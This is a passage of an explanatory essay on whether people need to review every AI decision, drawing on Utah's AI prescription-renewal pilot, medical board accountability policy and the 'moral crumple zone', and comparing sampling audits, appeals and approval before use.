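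According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), before each reduction in review, Nolla's prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time, and Nolla must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug. But 100 patients are too few to establish much about how often the software misses hard stops. If 20 of them were hard stops and the software caught all 20, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

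### Rare cases

A model that is more accurate on average can be worse for some people. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that medical models perform reliably on common cases but fail on rare ones that were scarce in their training data. In one of their examples, software trained on X-rays from patients of all ages can raise many false alarms on children's wrists because growing bones look different.

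Rare cases justify keeping a human reviewer only if the reviewer can recognise them and handles them better than the model. But most physicians have seen few patients with any particular rare disease. If a hospital knows that its software fails on children, it can send every child's scan to a radiologist and let the software read the adults' scans. Toma and Yusupov also suggest a second program that flags patients who differ from those in the training data. A person would need to review every case only if the aim were to catch exceptions that nobody had anticipated, and the reviewer would have to recognise them among thousands of ordinary cases.

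In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it. But Doctronic claims in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Doctronic has an interest in that claim, though where it is true, the software asks about new symptoms that the clinician would not hear about. It is fair to compare the software with the renewal a patient would otherwise get, which may not involve an appointment.

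### Circumstances and a hearing

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who helped run the 2024 trial, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. In a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, they argue that choosing a treatment is different because it has no single correct answer. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, as quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

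Suppose a guideline recommends a blood thinner for an 80-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. She falls often, lives alone and fears a serious bleed more than a stroke. If she declines the drug, no later test can show that she chose wrongly, even if she has a stroke, because her choice depended on which risk she preferred to take. Even if a model estimates both risks better than her doctor, those estimates alone don't determine whether she should take the drug.

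This is a good reason for a clinician to make the decision with the patient, but a poor reason to have one approve recommendations after only reading a file. A reviewer who never speaks to the woman will not learn that she fears bleeding.

The argument is weaker for school marks. Some of the Greek teachers objected that an AI grader would not know if a pupil had missed lessons through illness. Illness should affect whether the pupil gets extra time, another attempt or help with the work she missed. But an exam mark is meant to reflect the quality of the work, and pupils' marks would be harder to compare if each teacher adjusted them for circumstances.

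People may also want to be heard, whatever the outcome. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of research on patients' views, reports that patients want to be able to question AI judgements and correct the data or assumptions behind them. This differs from wanting a person to check every output, since a physician can approve a renewal without hearing from the patient. A patient who is refused a renewal gets a hearing if a physician takes her call.

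### Someone to answer for the decision

Parsons and Rodman consider accountability the clinician's lasting role. They say a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the result. They also expect someone who must answer for a result to weigh the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose".

That expectation has some support, since the students in Skitka's flight experiments made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy. But a personal stake can also distort a decision. An endocrinologist who fears blame for missing a cancer may order a biopsy she thinks her patient doesn't need.

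Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, makes a similar argument about diplomacy. He built himself a "second brain", an AI tool that organises speeches, transcripts and other material into a searchable database. *AI reshaping diplomacy* (Vaswani, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

Other governments need to know who can make promises on Singapore's behalf, and Singapore's parliament needs someone to question if a promise goes wrong. A more accurate model still couldn't fill either role. But ministers have always answered for briefings that they left to officials and did not check themselves. Balakrishnan's principle therefore requires a person to accept responsibility for using the tool, but it does not require anyone to review each output. A minister who expects to answer for a mistake still has a reason to arrange some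 checking.

### The moral crumple zone

Making a person answer for a decision can be unfair if she had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

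The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). She must justify what she does with a system's recommendation even if she cannot explain how the system reached it.

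Whether this creates a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she has. Under the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, it is fair to hold her responsible if she had the time, knowledge and power to prevent the error. The policy holds her equally responsible even if her hospital chose the software and allows her three minutes per patient.

Even a diligent physician may be unable to catch these errors. In a study described by Ashoo, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced physicians may do better. But if a board disciplined a junior doctor for missing such an error, it would be punishing her for something most of her peers would also have missed.

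The boards have a practical reason to focus on physicians, since a board can discipline a doctor but not a software company. Other bodies would have to hold the rest of the system accountable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes the clinician's duty to review outputs, legal liability, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor systems, and the vendor's duty to keep them accurate. The boards' policy is compatible with all four, but a hospital could cite the policy's phrase "ultimately responsible" as though it settled them all.

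Doctors disagree about who is responsible if a patient is harmed when AI was used. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, a small survey, the most common answer was the clinician alone (38%), but 62% wanted some combination of clinician, hospital and developer to share responsibility. Nobody chose the developer alone.

Utah has tried to avoid blaming clinicians. A Doctronic prescription renewal still has a named prescriber, but the state agreed not to take licensing action against a clinician whose only role was to be named. Patients can still sue the company, which has malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients, TechTarget reports.

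This is fairer to the clinician than holding her responsible for a decision she did not make. It also leaves little reason to put her name on the label, where a patient who reads it may reasonably believe that the clinician considered the case.

### Audits, appeals and approval before use

An organisation that stops reviewing every case can still involve people in other ways, each with a different purpose. It can have experts audit a sample of decisions, let those affected appeal to a person, or require someone to approve the system before use.

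| Purpose | Review of every case | Sampling audit | Human appeal | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Before they take effect, if the reviewer notices | Finds patterns, but most single errors stand | Only errors that somebody contests | Only faults that testing reveals |
| Handling exceptions | If the reviewer has the relevant facts | Seldom, and afterwards | Yes, if the person can explain her situation | Can exclude groups known to be at risk |
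| Someone who answers | The reviewer, often with little control | Whoever must act on the findings | The official who decides the appeal | The provider and whoever approved the system |
| A human hearing | Seldom, if the reviewer sees only a file | No | Yes, if the person can speak to the official | No |
| Legitimacy | If the reviewer can explain the decision | If the results are public | If people can realistically use it | If outsiders can examine the evidence |

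**Sampling audits** cost much less than full review and can reveal a fault that no single case would show, but they do little for the person whose case goes wrong. Suppose Doctronic's software makes 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are unsafe. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 5% sample about a 40% chance. Even with the 10% sample, an average of nine of the ten patients would take the drug without anyone having reviewed their case. An audit also needs someone with the power to suspend the system, or its findings will change nothing.

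**A human appeal** is the best of the three at giving people a hearing, and it lets reviewers spend their time on cases where somebody has a reason to object, as rescoring does in Texas. But people have to know about an error to appeal it, and very few appeal insurers' denials. Appeals would protect patients especially poorly from unsafe prescription renewals, because a patient who got the prescription she asked for has no reason to complain until it harms her.

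**Approval before use** puts the burden on the people who have the most control over the system. In Utah, a company must submit a patient safety plan before its pilot can start, and independent evaluators will assess the new products, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. But approval comes too early to catch a later decline. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

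Testing before use can find common faults, audits can detect a decline in performance, and appeals can correct wrongful refusals, so the three partly make up for one another's gaps. But none of them provides a person who can stop an unforeseen error before it takes effect. This matters little for a practice essay, because the teacher can correct the mark the next day. It matters much more if an AI summary leads a minister to thank a neighbouring government publicly for support it never offered, because that government will already have heard the statement by the time an audit or appeal finds the error.
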